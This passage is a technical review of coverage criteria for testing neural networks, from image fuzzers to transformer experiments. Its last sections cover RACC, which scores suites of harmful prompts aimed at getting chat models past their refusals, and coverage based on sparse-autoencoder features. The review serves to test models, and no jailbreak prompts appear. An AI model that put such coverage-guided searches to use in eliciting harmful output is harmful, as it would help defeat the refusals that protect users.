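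The team compared DeepHyperion with DLFuzz and DeepJanus, which alters the same curves and roads to find similar inputs that the system handles differently. Each tool ran for an hour on images of the digit 5. With a map of slant and boldness, DeepHyperion produced 7,292 misclassified images on average, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. It also found failures in over 250 more cells than either tool.

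The tools again ran for the same amount of time but generated different numbers of tests, and a tool that produces many more images has more chances to fill cells. DeepHyperion was also the only one of the three designed to fill the map used to compare them. Zohdinasab and colleagues did not measure neuron coverage, so their results don't show whether filling a new cell also produces new activity inside the network.

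For a simulated self-driving car, DeepHyperion found failures in up to 53 cells on average, 48 more than DeepJanus. These failures are easier to trust than the misclassified digits because leaving the lane is a failure whatever the road's shape. With digits, the program always counts 5 as the correct answer, but it can alter a digit repeatedly, so a 5 could gradually turn into a 6. The team relied on the curves to keep the digits realistic and did not have people check the failing images.

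A related method keeps the same generator but changes how novelty is measured. In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues describe in words the features that the most influential neurons respond to, and guide the fuzzer towards images that change this description. They report 21% to 61% more wrong predictions than with the best coverage criterion. However, the description covers what the network detects, so a change in it may reflect either new content or noise that misled the network.

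### When the label changes

If an image of a dog is changed into a recognisable cat, the coverage gain may well come from new content. But an apparent failure may not be real, because the seed's label no longer fits the image, as happened with the house numbers.

Searches for wrong predictions tend to select images whose true label no longer matches the seed's. They look for images on which the network disagrees with the seed's label, and changing the true label is an easy way to produce that disagreement. The problem should get worse as networks improve, because there are fewer genuine errors left to find.

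In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, searching for wrong predictions instead of coverage. Each model generated 100 seeds per task, and the search altered the ones the classifier labelled correctly. Two of 364 assessors then judged each failing image. The table gives the share of failing images that both assessors considered valid and that still showed the original class, calculated from the published counts for the larger of two step sizes.

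| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 60% | 44% | 86% |

Across all models, tasks and step sizes, human assessors confirmed 634 of 1,819 apparent failures, or 35%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images on which they disagreed count as unconfirmed. The VAE's good results on ImageNet rest on only 14 teddy bears and 25 pizzas. Stable Diffusion was the best of the three generators for pizzas but the worst for digits, so a newer generator does not solve the problem in general.

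Maryam and colleagues did not use automatic validators, because these don't detect when an image's label has changed. An object detector can instead check whether the original class is still present, but it also makes mistakes. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026), seven people and a detector judged 699 generated images and agreed on 521, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 images that showed the original object and accepted 79 that did not.

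### Newer generators

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents a more controlled method called HyNeA. It first generates an image with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. It then trains a small additional network for that one image, so that the tested classifier gives a chosen wrong answer while the pixels stay close to those of the first version.

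Twenty people judged images from HyNeA and two earlier generators. The original class was still present in 79% of HyNeA's images, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, a search based on Stable Diffusion, and 29% for Mimicry, which uses a GAN. The ranking is plausible, but the raters agreed only moderately, and each saw just two GIFTbench images.

HyNeA succeeds partly because it changes images less. Its penalty on pixel differences helps preserve the label but also limits new content. When compared using a separate network's features, its images of ImageNet classes were more varied than those of the other two generators. But each test starts from a newly generated image, so much of that variety may come from the starting images rather than the alterations.

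HyNeA does not use coverage. *AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) uses both NC and a GAN, but its GAN makes adversarial changes that people are not meant to notice. A generative model can therefore inject noise as well as change content. Guo and colleagues list GenFuzzer with two other fuzzers that combine generative models and neuron-level feedback, and consider the combination relatively underexplored.

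### Separating content from the generator's traces

Even a correctly labeled image can raise coverage because the network responds to flaws in the image instead of the new animal or pose. Repainting may leave an unnatural edge around the new object, and Yuan and colleagues note that DeepWalk's backgrounds are relatively blurry. Quality checks such as FID and CLIP remove some bad images, but they don't measure how much of the coverage gain comes from these flaws.

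Neither team reports the simple control of using the generator without changing an image's content. GenFuzzer could repaint a dog as a similar dog in the same position. DeepWalk could find a photograph's coordinates and decode them unchanged. If these pictures raise coverage about as much as those with a new animal or pose, traces left by the generator explain most of the gain.

The comparison would also need the same number of images in each group, the same starting set, and people who check the labels without knowing how each image was made. Adding an equal number of real photographs of the new animal or pose would show how much coverage that content adds without a generator.

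## Language models: noise, errors and new text compared

Most of the experiments so far used images. Ren and colleagues ran four experiments on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They asked whether coverage responds to errors, to varied texts and to a balance of classes, and whether it helps a fuzzer find failures. The first experiment is the most relevant to noise, because it compares changes that cause errors with similar changes that do not.

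Earlier, in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues built a coverage measure for the attention layers of transformers and used it to shrink existing test suites by more than 60% on average. Ren and colleagues tested seven other criteria: NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, the repaired NLC that ignores any input that would lower the score, and causal coverage. Causal coverage treats the network as a graph of causes and effects, and measures the share of connections between neurons that can be recovered from the activations.

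The experiments used three kinds of transformer. Encoders such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoders such as Llama-2 produce text one token at a time, and T5 combines the two. The tasks were to classify news stories, judge sentiment, recognise equivalent questions, decide whether one sentence follows from another, translate and summarise.

### Neurons and words

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention module that combines information from all the tokens and a feed-forward network that then processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues count four groups of numbers as neurons: the attention module's outputs before and after it mixes its parallel parts, and the feed-forward network's middle and final outputs. They leave out the numbers that determine how much information each token takes from the others, which they regard as intermediate steps. In the 110-million-parameter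 version of BERT, this gives 5,376 neurons per block and 64,512 in all twelve blocks.

Each neuron produces one activation per token, but the coverage criteria need one per input, so the team takes the average. For a text x with m tokens,

a_n(x) = (a_n(x, 1) + … + a_n(x, m)) / m

where a_n(x, i) is the activation of neuron n at token i. In a text of 20 tokens, a neuron with an activation of 0.8 on every token averages 0.8 and passes an NC threshold of 0.75. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and zero on the rest averages 0.5 and fails. The team chose averaging by analogy with image networks, where testers commonly average a filter's output over all positions, and because it gives a stable score at a reasonable cost.

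### Harmless changes and changes that cause errors

The first experiment starts with 5,000 texts that the model classifies correctly, with equal numbers from each class. The team made a second set of 5,000 by changing characters or words without changing the model's predictions. They made a third set of 5,000 using standard attacks, which search for small changes that do alter the prediction. In their example from the question task, misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change the prediction but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reverses it, even though neither misspelling would change how a person reads the question.

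The table shows how much coverage rose when each altered set was added separately to the original texts. The two sets are the same size, so suite size can't explain a difference between their gains. Gains are in percentage points, except for NLC, which isn't a percentage and is shown multiplied by 100.

| Criterion | Decoders, noise | Decoders, errors | Encoders, noise | Encoders, errors | Encoder-decoder, noise | Encoder-decoder, errors |
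|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 slices | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| NLC | −1.9 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Summed over all 33 combinations of setting and model type, harmless noise raised coverage about 95% as much as errors did. The clearest exception is NC at a threshold of 0.75 on decoders, where errors raised coverage more than twice as much as noise did. At lower thresholds, some models had too little room for coverage to grow to allow a comparison. BERT's original texts, for example, already covered 100% of its neurons at 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5.

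The paper gives the average extra gain from errors as 0.32 percentage points in its abstract and main finding, but as 0.28 in the discussion of the results. The 0.28 figure comes from total gains of 2.849 for errors and 2.757 for noise. The published cells add up to 1.596 and 1.520, which gives an average of 0.23 points. All three averages are tiny compared with a 20-point rise in NBC.

The team checked whether such small differences were due to chance by repeating the measurement on five subsamples and running paired t-tests, which compare the two gains within each subsample. Errors produced significantly larger gains than noise in 16 of the 26 cases with a test result. Six of the other ten cases involve the two versions of NLC. The tests suggest that errors add something on most criteria, but a reliable difference can still be too small to be useful. The p-values also need some caution.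 For NBC on the encoder-decoder model, the test gives p = 0.064 in favour of errors, although noise had the larger average gain. A one-sided test on those averages would give a value above 0.5.

Even the small difference may not come from the errors. An attack searches for the words that most affect the model's prediction and can keep changing a text until the prediction flips. The harmless set contains only changes that failed to flip it. Ren and colleagues made the two kinds of change similar, but they did not match the number of edits in each pair of texts, so the texts that cause errors may just contain more edits.

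The team concludes that coverage rises mainly because the added texts are new. The experiment supports this if "new" means only that the model has not processed the exact text before. A question with a typo is new in that sense, even though it means the same as the original. The team did not try a third addition of 5,000 unaltered texts, which would have shown whether new content raises coverage more than typos do.

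### Boundaries set by a few thousand texts

The NBC and SNAC gains are suspiciously large. The 5,000 original texts alone had a SNAC of 45% on Llama-2 and 50% on BERT and T5, although ordinary test data should push few neurons outside their training range when the training set is large.

The likely reason is that Ren and colleagues measured the ranges on a small sample. If the baseline and the test suite each contain 5,000 similar texts, a neuron's highest activation is equally likely to come from either, so SNAC should be about 50%. With the news task's 120,000 training texts as the baseline, it should be about 4%. The team defines the range by the training set, but later mentions sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 when discussing how it chose its suites and baselines.

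Computing a full baseline for a language model takes a lot of time and storage. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) excluded KMNC, NBC and SNAC because of the time needed to find each neuron's range on all the training data. Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries, which they estimated at 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

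With a small baseline, NBC and SNAC can count an ordinary activation as extreme. The missing control is another 5,000 unaltered texts, which by the same reasoning should raise SNAC from 50% to about 67%, a rough estimate of a 17-point gain. The harmless noise raised it by 19 to 22 points, so a typo in each of 5,000 texts seems to have pushed at least as many neurons past their old limits as 5,000 new texts would have. The estimate assumes that the baseline had about 5,000 texts from the same source, which only the authors can confirm.

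### Real texts against copies of a few

The second experiment follows the white-noise design of Yuan and colleagues. The team took a tenth of the 5,000 original texts and added slightly altered copies to bring the suite back to 5,000. (A tenth would be 500, but the paper also gives the number as 100.) A larger suite contained more copies of the same originals. The team expected the full set of original texts to score highest, followed by the larger suite of copies and then the smaller one. The table gives the results for Llama-2 on the classification tasks.

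| Criterion | Real texts | Altered copies, larger suite | Altered copies, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 37.1% | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| KMNC, 100 slices | 87.5% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| NBC | 45.0% | 36.2% | 26.3% |
| SNAC | 45.1% | 36.4% | 26.5% |
| NLC | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| Causal coverage | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The team counted 26 of 33 classification cases in which the expected order held, and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. These add up to 44 of 55, but the paper's main finding gives 44 of 56, and the 26 of 33 in its introduction omits translation and summarisation. One of the 44 is also wrong, because T5's real texts scored 0.479 on the repaired NLC, below the 0.481 for the larger suite of copies, so the correct total is 43.

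This count combines two questions, whether real texts score higher than copies and whether more copies score higher than fewer. At equal size, the real texts scored higher than the copies in 52 of the 55 cases and tied in the other three, all on NC at a low threshold. NLC met the full order in only one of five cases, but the real texts always scored highest. In the other four, the larger suite of copies scored slightly below the smaller one, which is hardly a fault in a measure of spread. On the older criteria, making more copies raised the score, and on NBC for Llama-2 it closed about half of the gap to the real texts.

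The result is the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found for NC, KMNC and SNAC on CIFAR-10. The two studies measured different things, so the contrast doesn't show that these criteria work better on language than on images. Yuan and colleagues reported gains over the training data, which had already filled the common slices. The scores here are totals for each suite, so for NC and KMNC the starting set is empty. Five thousand different texts will easily fill the slices that ordinary language reaches, while copies of a few hundred texts leave many of them empty.

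NBC and SNAC compare a suite with earlier data, but the baseline is small, so much ordinary activity falls outside its range. Real texts can then score well just by being numerous and varied. Repeating the experiment and measuring gains over the full training set would show whether text really differs from images here. Noise would quite possibly score higher again.

Noise also contributes substantially to the copies' score. On the same assumptions, 500 unaltered texts should have a SNAC of about 9%. The suite of 500 originals and 4,500 copies reached 26% to 32%, depending on the model. Slight changes to old texts may have roughly tripled their boundary coverage, though an equal number of real texts still had higher coverage.

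In a further test, the team kept the suite size fixed and made the copies from larger and larger samples of originals. Coverage generally rose with the number of originals.

### New classes, new topics and paraphrases

The third experiment is better evidence that coverage responds to content, because it adds no noise. Ren and colleagues took 2,500 texts from one class, then added 2,500 more from either the same class or a different one. The table gives the NBC of each suite.

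| Suite | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 texts, one class | 31.3% | 39.9% | 30.8% |
| 5,000 texts, one class | 32.7% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| 5,000 texts, two classes | 45.0% | 49.6% | 49.1% |

On Llama-2, adding texts of the same class raised coverage by 1.4 points, while adding the same number from another class raised it by 13.7. On the other two models, texts from another class added more than four times as much coverage as texts of the same class. The pattern was the same for NC at a threshold of 0.75, with gains on BERT of 8.5 and 24 points. Across all criteria and models, the expected order held in 30 of 33 cases. The published scores match this total if one causal coverage score of 0.11 is a misprint for 0.011.

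The gap is large, but the team had trained these models to tell the classes apart. A model that has learned to separate good reviews from bad ones must produce different activations for the two somewhere, and the criteria detect this difference. A new topic that the models were not trained to distinguish might have a smaller effect.

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, ran a test that avoids this problem. They tested LLaMA2-7B and two other general-purpose models on questions from a collection designed to provoke false answers. For each suite, they took 100 questions from one, two, three or all of the collection's categories and altered them at random to produce 1,000 tests. Every suite therefore had the same number of seeds and tests, and the same kinds of alteration. On LLaMA2-7B, the share of neurons that passed a threshold at least once while the model was answering rose from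 90.8% with one category to 99.6% with all of them. The share that ranked among the most active in their layer at least once rose from 18.8% to 32.1%. Both measures were also higher with all categories than with one on the other two models. The extra coverage must come from the wider range of questions or from the answers they led to.

Unlike a new topic, a paraphrase keeps the meaning while changing most of the words. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary queries, had GPT-4 rephrase 500 of them and checked by hand that the answers stayed similar. For example, "What is the capital of France?" became "Name the capital city of France." They added these paraphrases to the suite or used them to replace 500 of the original queries. The table gives the average relative change in the attention layers of four models, from OPT-125M to Gemma-2-27B.

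| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 queries swapped for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| NC | +3.2% | −4.0% |
| TKNC | +7.5% | −5.6% |
| TKNP | +33.0% | −0.2% |
| Cluster-based coverage | +24.1% | −5.6% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +0.7% |

The 500 additions enlarged the suite by a third and raised TKNP by almost exactly a third. Zhou and colleagues marked only one top neuron in each layer, yet nearly every paraphrase produced a combination of top neurons that no other query had produced, so TKNP was in effect a count of texts. NC rose far less when paraphrases were added, and it fell when paraphrases replaced other queries in a suite of equal size.

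The significance of the drop in coverage depends on which queries the team removed. If they removed unrelated queries and kept the originals of the paraphrases, the suite lost a third of its content, and the drop shows that new questions add more coverage than new wordings. But the paper also describes the swap as replacing queries with their own paraphrases. In that case the suite kept all its content, and the drop would reflect GPT-4's style. Zhou and colleagues expected coverage to drop because there would be fewer unique queries, which fits the first reading better.

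### Fuzzing with text

In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Starting from 1,000 test texts, the fuzzer replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words. The researchers excluded word swaps because these can change the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". The guided fuzzer kept an altered text for further changes if the text raised coverage, while the baseline altered texts at random. Each run produced 10,000 texts.

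| Guidance | Texts that changed the prediction | Fall in output quality on translation and summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| NC | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| NBC | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

NC found 15 more failures than random changes did, a difference well within chance. NBC and SNAC each found over 200 more. With all three criteria, the share of failures rose 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 3.35%, which doesn't match any figure in the results.

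Ren and colleagues suggest that the criteria complement each other and that the search gradually builds on weak but useful signals. A simpler explanation is that the guided fuzzer changes texts more heavily, because it alters texts it has already altered, whereas the baseline apparently starts from the original texts each time. Several changes in a row are more likely to flip a prediction than one. Combining the criteria would add to this effect, because a text then qualifies for further changes if any of the three scores rises.

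The obvious control is a fuzzer that stores altered texts at random, at the same rate as the guided one. In *LeCov*, Xie and colleagues used random storage as one baseline and reported a higher success rate with coverage guidance than with competing methods. This is encouraging, but their criteria and models differ from those here, so it doesn't show where the extra 456 failures came from.

Some of the failures may also be false. A change of tense can alter what a sentence claims, and a good translation should follow the change. The quality score, BLEU, measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference translation or summary. If the reference still has the old tense, a correct translation loses points. Running time also matters. The combined search took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for the other tasks. Without a time for random changes,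 we can't tell how many more texts a tester could have tried with them in the same period.

### What averaging over words may hide

Averaging shrinks any activity confined to a few words. If a typo raises a neuron's activation by 10 at one token and leaves the rest unchanged, the neuron's average rises by 0.5 in a text of 20 tokens and by 0.05 in a text of 200. Texts in one of the team's datasets average 233 words and those in the others average fewer than 40, so the same typo changes the neuron's average much less in the first. Short texts can also meet boundary criteria more easily, because an average over a few words can more easily reach an extreme value. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about search systems that condense a document into one list of numbers, where averaging smooths and dilutes the meaning of a text with several sentences.

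Averaging activations over all positions could partly explain why errors increased coverage only slightly more than harmless noise did. A BERT classifier normally makes its prediction from the first position in the text, and a decoder from the last. An error has to show at that position, but in a text of 40 tokens it contributes only a fortieth of the average, and changes at the other 39 positions may hide it. The small difference between errors and noise therefore applies to averaged activations, and a test that uses the activations at the deciding position might find a larger one.

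Zhou and colleagues read neuron activity only at the last token of the query, because that position can draw on everything before it. *LeCov* counts a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold at any step, which captures brief activity but makes full coverage much easier to reach. *LeCov* also proposes a stricter version that requires a neuron to pass the threshold more than a set number of times.

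Research on probes, simple classifiers that read a property of a text from a model's activations, suggests that no single way of summarizing activations across a text is best for every property. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested probes for environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news. The most accurate probe used the last token for environmental topics and each neuron's maximum over the text for the other two. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging detected sentiment slightly better than the last token did, though not significantly, and that the maximum was worse in all six comparisons. Sentiment usually runs through a whole text, so an average should preserve it fairly well. These studies measured how well probes detect a known property, not coverage, but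 they are evidence against simply replacing the average with the maximum.

Averaging also gives every neuron equal weight, whatever the tester wants to find. *RACC* (2026) argues that this adds noise in safety tests, so it measures coverage of safety-related concepts instead.

### Older models and current ones

Ren and colleagues found similar success rates on BERT (2018), T5 (2019) and Llama-2 (2023), and concluded that size makes no difference between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. But the three models also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Until someone repeats the tests on current models, the results are best read as describing only these older ones.

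The definition of a neuron may also need to change for language models. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which replace a block's single feed-forward network with many smaller ones. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that a standard model of this kind has a router that sends each token to a fixed number of experts and gives the others no weight. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examines a version of Gemma 4 that has 128 such experts in a layer and selects eight for each token, alongside one that all tokens share.

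If the router spread tokens evenly, each selected expert would process one token in sixteen. If skipped tokens count as zeros, a neuron would then need an average activation above 12 on the processed tokens to exceed an NC threshold of 0.75. Leaving out the skipped tokens avoids this, but in a 20-token text the average would cover only one or two tokens. With either method, a typo that sends a token to a different expert could activate a new set of neurons without changing the text's meaning.

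## Safety prompts: counting concepts instead of neurons

A tester who only wants to know whether a language model refuses harmful requests may not need to count every neuron. Much of a model's activity depends on a prompt's grammar, style or subject, and a new prompt can change all of these without testing refusal any further. *RACC*, by Wei and colleagues, therefore counts a few dozen directions in the model's activity that should correspond to kinds of harm, instead of neurons. Dola's coverage of learned image features uses a similar idea but needs a separate generative model, while RACC uses the tested model's own activity.

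### Three requirements for a safety score

Wei and colleagues start from how a tester would want coverage to behave. Rewording a prompt already in the suite should not raise coverage, because many sets of harmful prompts come from language models and are repetitive. Irrelevant prompts, such as ordinary harmless instructions, should not raise it either. Prompts that get the model to produce harmful content should raise it most.

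The requirements about rewordings and irrelevant prompts concern meaning, but under the one about effective prompts, the score must reward success. An effective prompt may deal with a subject that the suite already covers. Kim and colleagues made the same objection in image testing, where a suite that finds many faults need not have high coverage.

### From hidden states to directions

A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. Wei and colleagues ran a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of a benchmark, and recorded the hidden states in layers 15 to 18 of 32. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the recorded states differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. They kept 64 directions. For a new prompt x with hidden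 state h(x), the activation of direction j is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ0)

where v_j is the direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, and μ0 is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts. The dot means that the program multiplies matching numbers and adds up the products.

RACC has six scores, each averaged over the four layers. Three adapt NC, TKNC and KMNC from neurons to directions. The NC version is the share of directions that at least one prompt activates above 5. The TKNC version is the share that rank among the two most active for at least one prompt, and the KMNC version is the share of each direction's ten intensity slices that the suite covers.

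The other three scores deal with combinations. One is the share of direction pairs for which a single prompt activates both directions above 2.5. For the other two, the program first sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters. One is the number of clusters that the suite reaches, and the other is the number with at least one test prompt more than 8 units from their centre.

In this example, a hidden state has only three numbers and the calibration average is (2, 1, 4). The method has kept two directions, (1, 0, 0) for fraud and (0, 1, 0) for weapons. The tester adds four prompts, one at a time.

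| Prompt added | Hidden state | Activation (fraud, weapons) | Directions covered | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request about fraud | (8, 1, 4) | (6, 0) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Same request, reworded | (8.5, 1.5, 4) | (6.5, 0.5) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Irrelevant question | (3, 2, 30) | (1, 1) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Request about both | (5, 7, 4) | (3, 6) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The irrelevant question is further from the calibration average than any other prompt, but nearly all of that distance comes from the third number, which neither direction uses. RACC would also miss a new kind of harm that showed up only in that number.

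The formula depends on an arbitrary choice by the software, because a principal direction and its opposite are equally valid results of the analysis. A prompt with an activation of −6 covers nothing, but it would have covered the direction if the software had picked the opposite sign. Wei and colleagues describe the activation as a magnitude, but their formula keeps the sign. Taking absolute values would remove the ambiguity.

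### What padding does to the scores

Wei and colleagues tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. The harmful requests came from SorryBench, which has over 400 in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands in ten. They added one of four things to a suite of ordinary harmful requests: more ordinary harmful requests, rewordings written by Vicuna, harmless instructions from a public dataset, or prompts that had succeeded in getting harmful output. All four enlarged suites were the same size. In a second set of suites, they replaced some of the original requests instead, which kept the suite size unchanged.

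The table shows the change in coverage relative to the original suite, averaged over the three models. The RACC figure is the average of the six scores, and the neuron figure is the average of five older criteria: NC, TKNC, TKNP, NLC and the cluster-based coverage from *TensorFuzz*.

| Change to the suite | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neurons | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
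| Ordinary harmful requests added | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings added | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless instructions added | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Effective prompts added | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| Rewordings swapped in | −7.0% | −0.6% | −8.3% | +6.7% |
| Harmless instructions swapped in | −4.9% | +16.8% | −9.6% | +30.4% |
| Effective prompts swapped in | +3.3% | +1.6% | +11.3% | +0.7% |

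Harmless instructions add little to RACC's coverage, as they should. Rewordings should also add little, but on ORBench they added about 60% as much coverage as the same number of new harmful requests.

Harmless instructions produced the largest gain of the four additions on all five neuron criteria, on both benchmarks. This is a failure for a safety tester, but it is encouraging for the wider question of whether new content raises neuron coverage, because the harmless instructions add subjects and tasks that a suite of harmful requests lacks. The neuron criteria do worse with rewordings, which raised coverage nearly as much as new harmful requests on SorryBench and almost three times as much on ORBench, though part of that may reflect Vicuna's writing style.

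The neuron averages make the underlying changes look larger than they are. NC started at 99% or 100% on all three models, so it could hardly rise. On ORBench, the original suites averaged only 3.5 to 7.75 TKNP patterns, so two to eight extra patterns raised TKNP by 49% to 107%, which pulled up the average of all five criteria.

Wei and colleagues also used the scores to filter a pool of prompts, half of which were rewordings or harmless instructions. They ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage each would add to a fixed starting suite, and took the top half. With RACC, 70% of the selected prompts were useful on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench, compared with 25% and 38% for the neuron criteria. Choosing at random would give 50%. The neuron criteria tended to rank useful prompts lower, so taking the bottom half instead would give about 75% and 62%, close to RACC's results. A classifier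 that recognises harmful requests might do as well as either method, but the study did not include one.

### Whether effective prompts really score highest

On average, effective prompts increased RACC coverage more than ordinary harmful requests did, but not consistently. On Vicuna with SorryBench, the two gains were nearly identical, at 7.63% and 7.62%.

Another set of results on Vicuna contradicts the claim more directly. To check that their settings did not matter, the team tried three values of one setting for each of the six scores on both benchmarks, which gives 36 comparisons. Effective prompts gained less than ordinary harmful requests in 29 of them, the same in three and more in four, although the paper's text describes the opposite pattern. Harmless instructions gained less than ordinary harmful requests in 31 of the 36, so RACC's resistance to irrelevant prompts is much better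 supported.

Some of the 36 comparisons used the same default settings as the main experiment on ORBench, in which effective prompts had scored higher on all six measures. The outcome may therefore depend on which prompts the team happened to draw. Effective prompts may also be less varied than a random selection, because a model tends to fail on certain subjects. If so, a measure of variety should give them a lower score.

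### What the calibration set decides

The best evidence that RACC responds to content comes from suites of 100 harmful prompts each, which covered two, five or ten categories of harm. The RACC average was 21% higher with five categories than with two, and 52% higher with ten. The neuron average was 4% lower with five categories than with two, and 1% higher with ten. *LeCov* had found that neuron coverage rises with the number of question categories, but its scores started lower than in this test, where NC was already about 99% with two categories.

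In another test, Wei and colleagues built the calibration set from only two of the ten ORBench categories, then compared 100-prompt suites, each drawn from two categories. Coverage was highest when both of a suite's categories were in the calibration set, 10% lower when only one was, and 25% lower when neither was. The team presents this as proof that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. It also means that a suite made up entirely of unforeseen harms scores lower than one that repeats the expected kinds, so a search guided by RACC would tend to move away from harms the tester had not thought of.

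The loss is only a quarter, so directions learned from two kinds of harm evidently capture much that other kinds share. The directions may reflect subject matter more than harmfulness. Every calibration prompt is harmful, so the analysis finds differences among harmful requests but can't learn how they differ from harmless ones. In the ORBench suite for Vicuna, the prompt that added the most pairs of directions was an entirely harmless-sounding question about how to protect user data from hackers. It activated 24 of the 64 directions, and thus 276 pairs.

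The harmless instructions in the padding experiment probably scored low because they dealt with other subjects. Harmless questions about fraud, weapons or hacking would be a harder test of RACC, but the study doesn't include any.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Instead of choosing 100 prompts, a tester can try to learn the model's concepts from a large body of text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few learned units, called features, out of a very large collection. For a hidden state x and a table of weights W, it computes

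z = ReLU(x × W)

x̂ = z × Wᵀ

where z lists the activations of the features and x̂ is the rebuilt state. Training keeps x̂ close to x while forcing nearly all of z to be zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then match a single concept, which individual neurons often fail to do.

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on about 711,000 queries, using the hidden states of layer 16 of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The network has 65,536 features, of which at most 20 can be active for any one token. One feature responds to questions about robbing or stealing, another to requests for help with cheating in exams, and a third only to the word "According".

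To decide which features matter for a task, GPT-4o-mini reads the ten passages that activate each one most strongly, describes what they have in common and rates how relevant it is. A feature is active in a text if its highest activation at any token exceeds a threshold. Feature activation coverage is then

FAC = (relevant features active in at least one generated text) / (relevant features active in at least one anchor text)

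where the anchor texts are a large collection that stands for the task as a whole.

The published scores seem to use a narrower count that includes only relevant features missing from the starting data. For toxic-request detection, the anchor texts activated 214 such features, and the reported coverage of 81.78% matches 175 out of 214. The scores for the other tasks also match fractions of their missing features. The figures are therefore coverage gains over the starting data. One task had only five missing features, so covering one more raises its score by 20 percentage points.

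Li and colleagues generated data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), not for testing. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few candidate texts from the feature's description. The program then shows the language model one candidate that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, has it write new texts, and keeps those that pass the threshold.

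### Which kind of diversity was useful

Across the synthetic datasets, the correlation between FAC and the quality of the resulting classifier was 0.95 for the toxicity task and between 0.72 and 0.88 for the other tasks. Ordinary measures of diversity did much worse on toxicity. The share of distinct words in a dataset had a correlation of about −0.58 with quality, and the share of distinct pairs of grammatical categories about −0.66. Measures of how widely the texts spread in an embedding space, which places texts with similar meanings close together, had weak and inconsistent correlations.

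Each point is a whole dataset, so there are probably few of them. The dataset that Li and colleagues built to maximise FAC also gave the best classifier. A more controlled experiment varied the share of missing features that the new data targeted. It measured quality with a score that goes up when a classifier finds more toxic requests with fewer false alarms. The score rose from 45.6% to 49.1% as the share went from 30% to 100%. It also rose steadily when the number of new texts stayed at 200, so covering more features helped even without more texts.

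The team also compared ways of choosing what the data should cover. Targeting clusters of hidden states gave a score of 45.6%, targeting randomly chosen autoencoder features gave 50.6%, and targeting missing relevant features gave 62.6%. The 12-point gap between the last two suggests that the choice of concepts matters more here than the use of an autoencoder.

These results show that new content, as the autoencoder and GPT-4o-mini define it, can make better training data, but not that it makes better tests. A classifier may well have misclassified a text before learning something new from it, but the experiments did not count failures before training. The benefit also depends on the task. Gains on mathematics and programming problems were at most about 1.5 percentage points, which Li and colleagues attribute to reasoning being spread over several layers.

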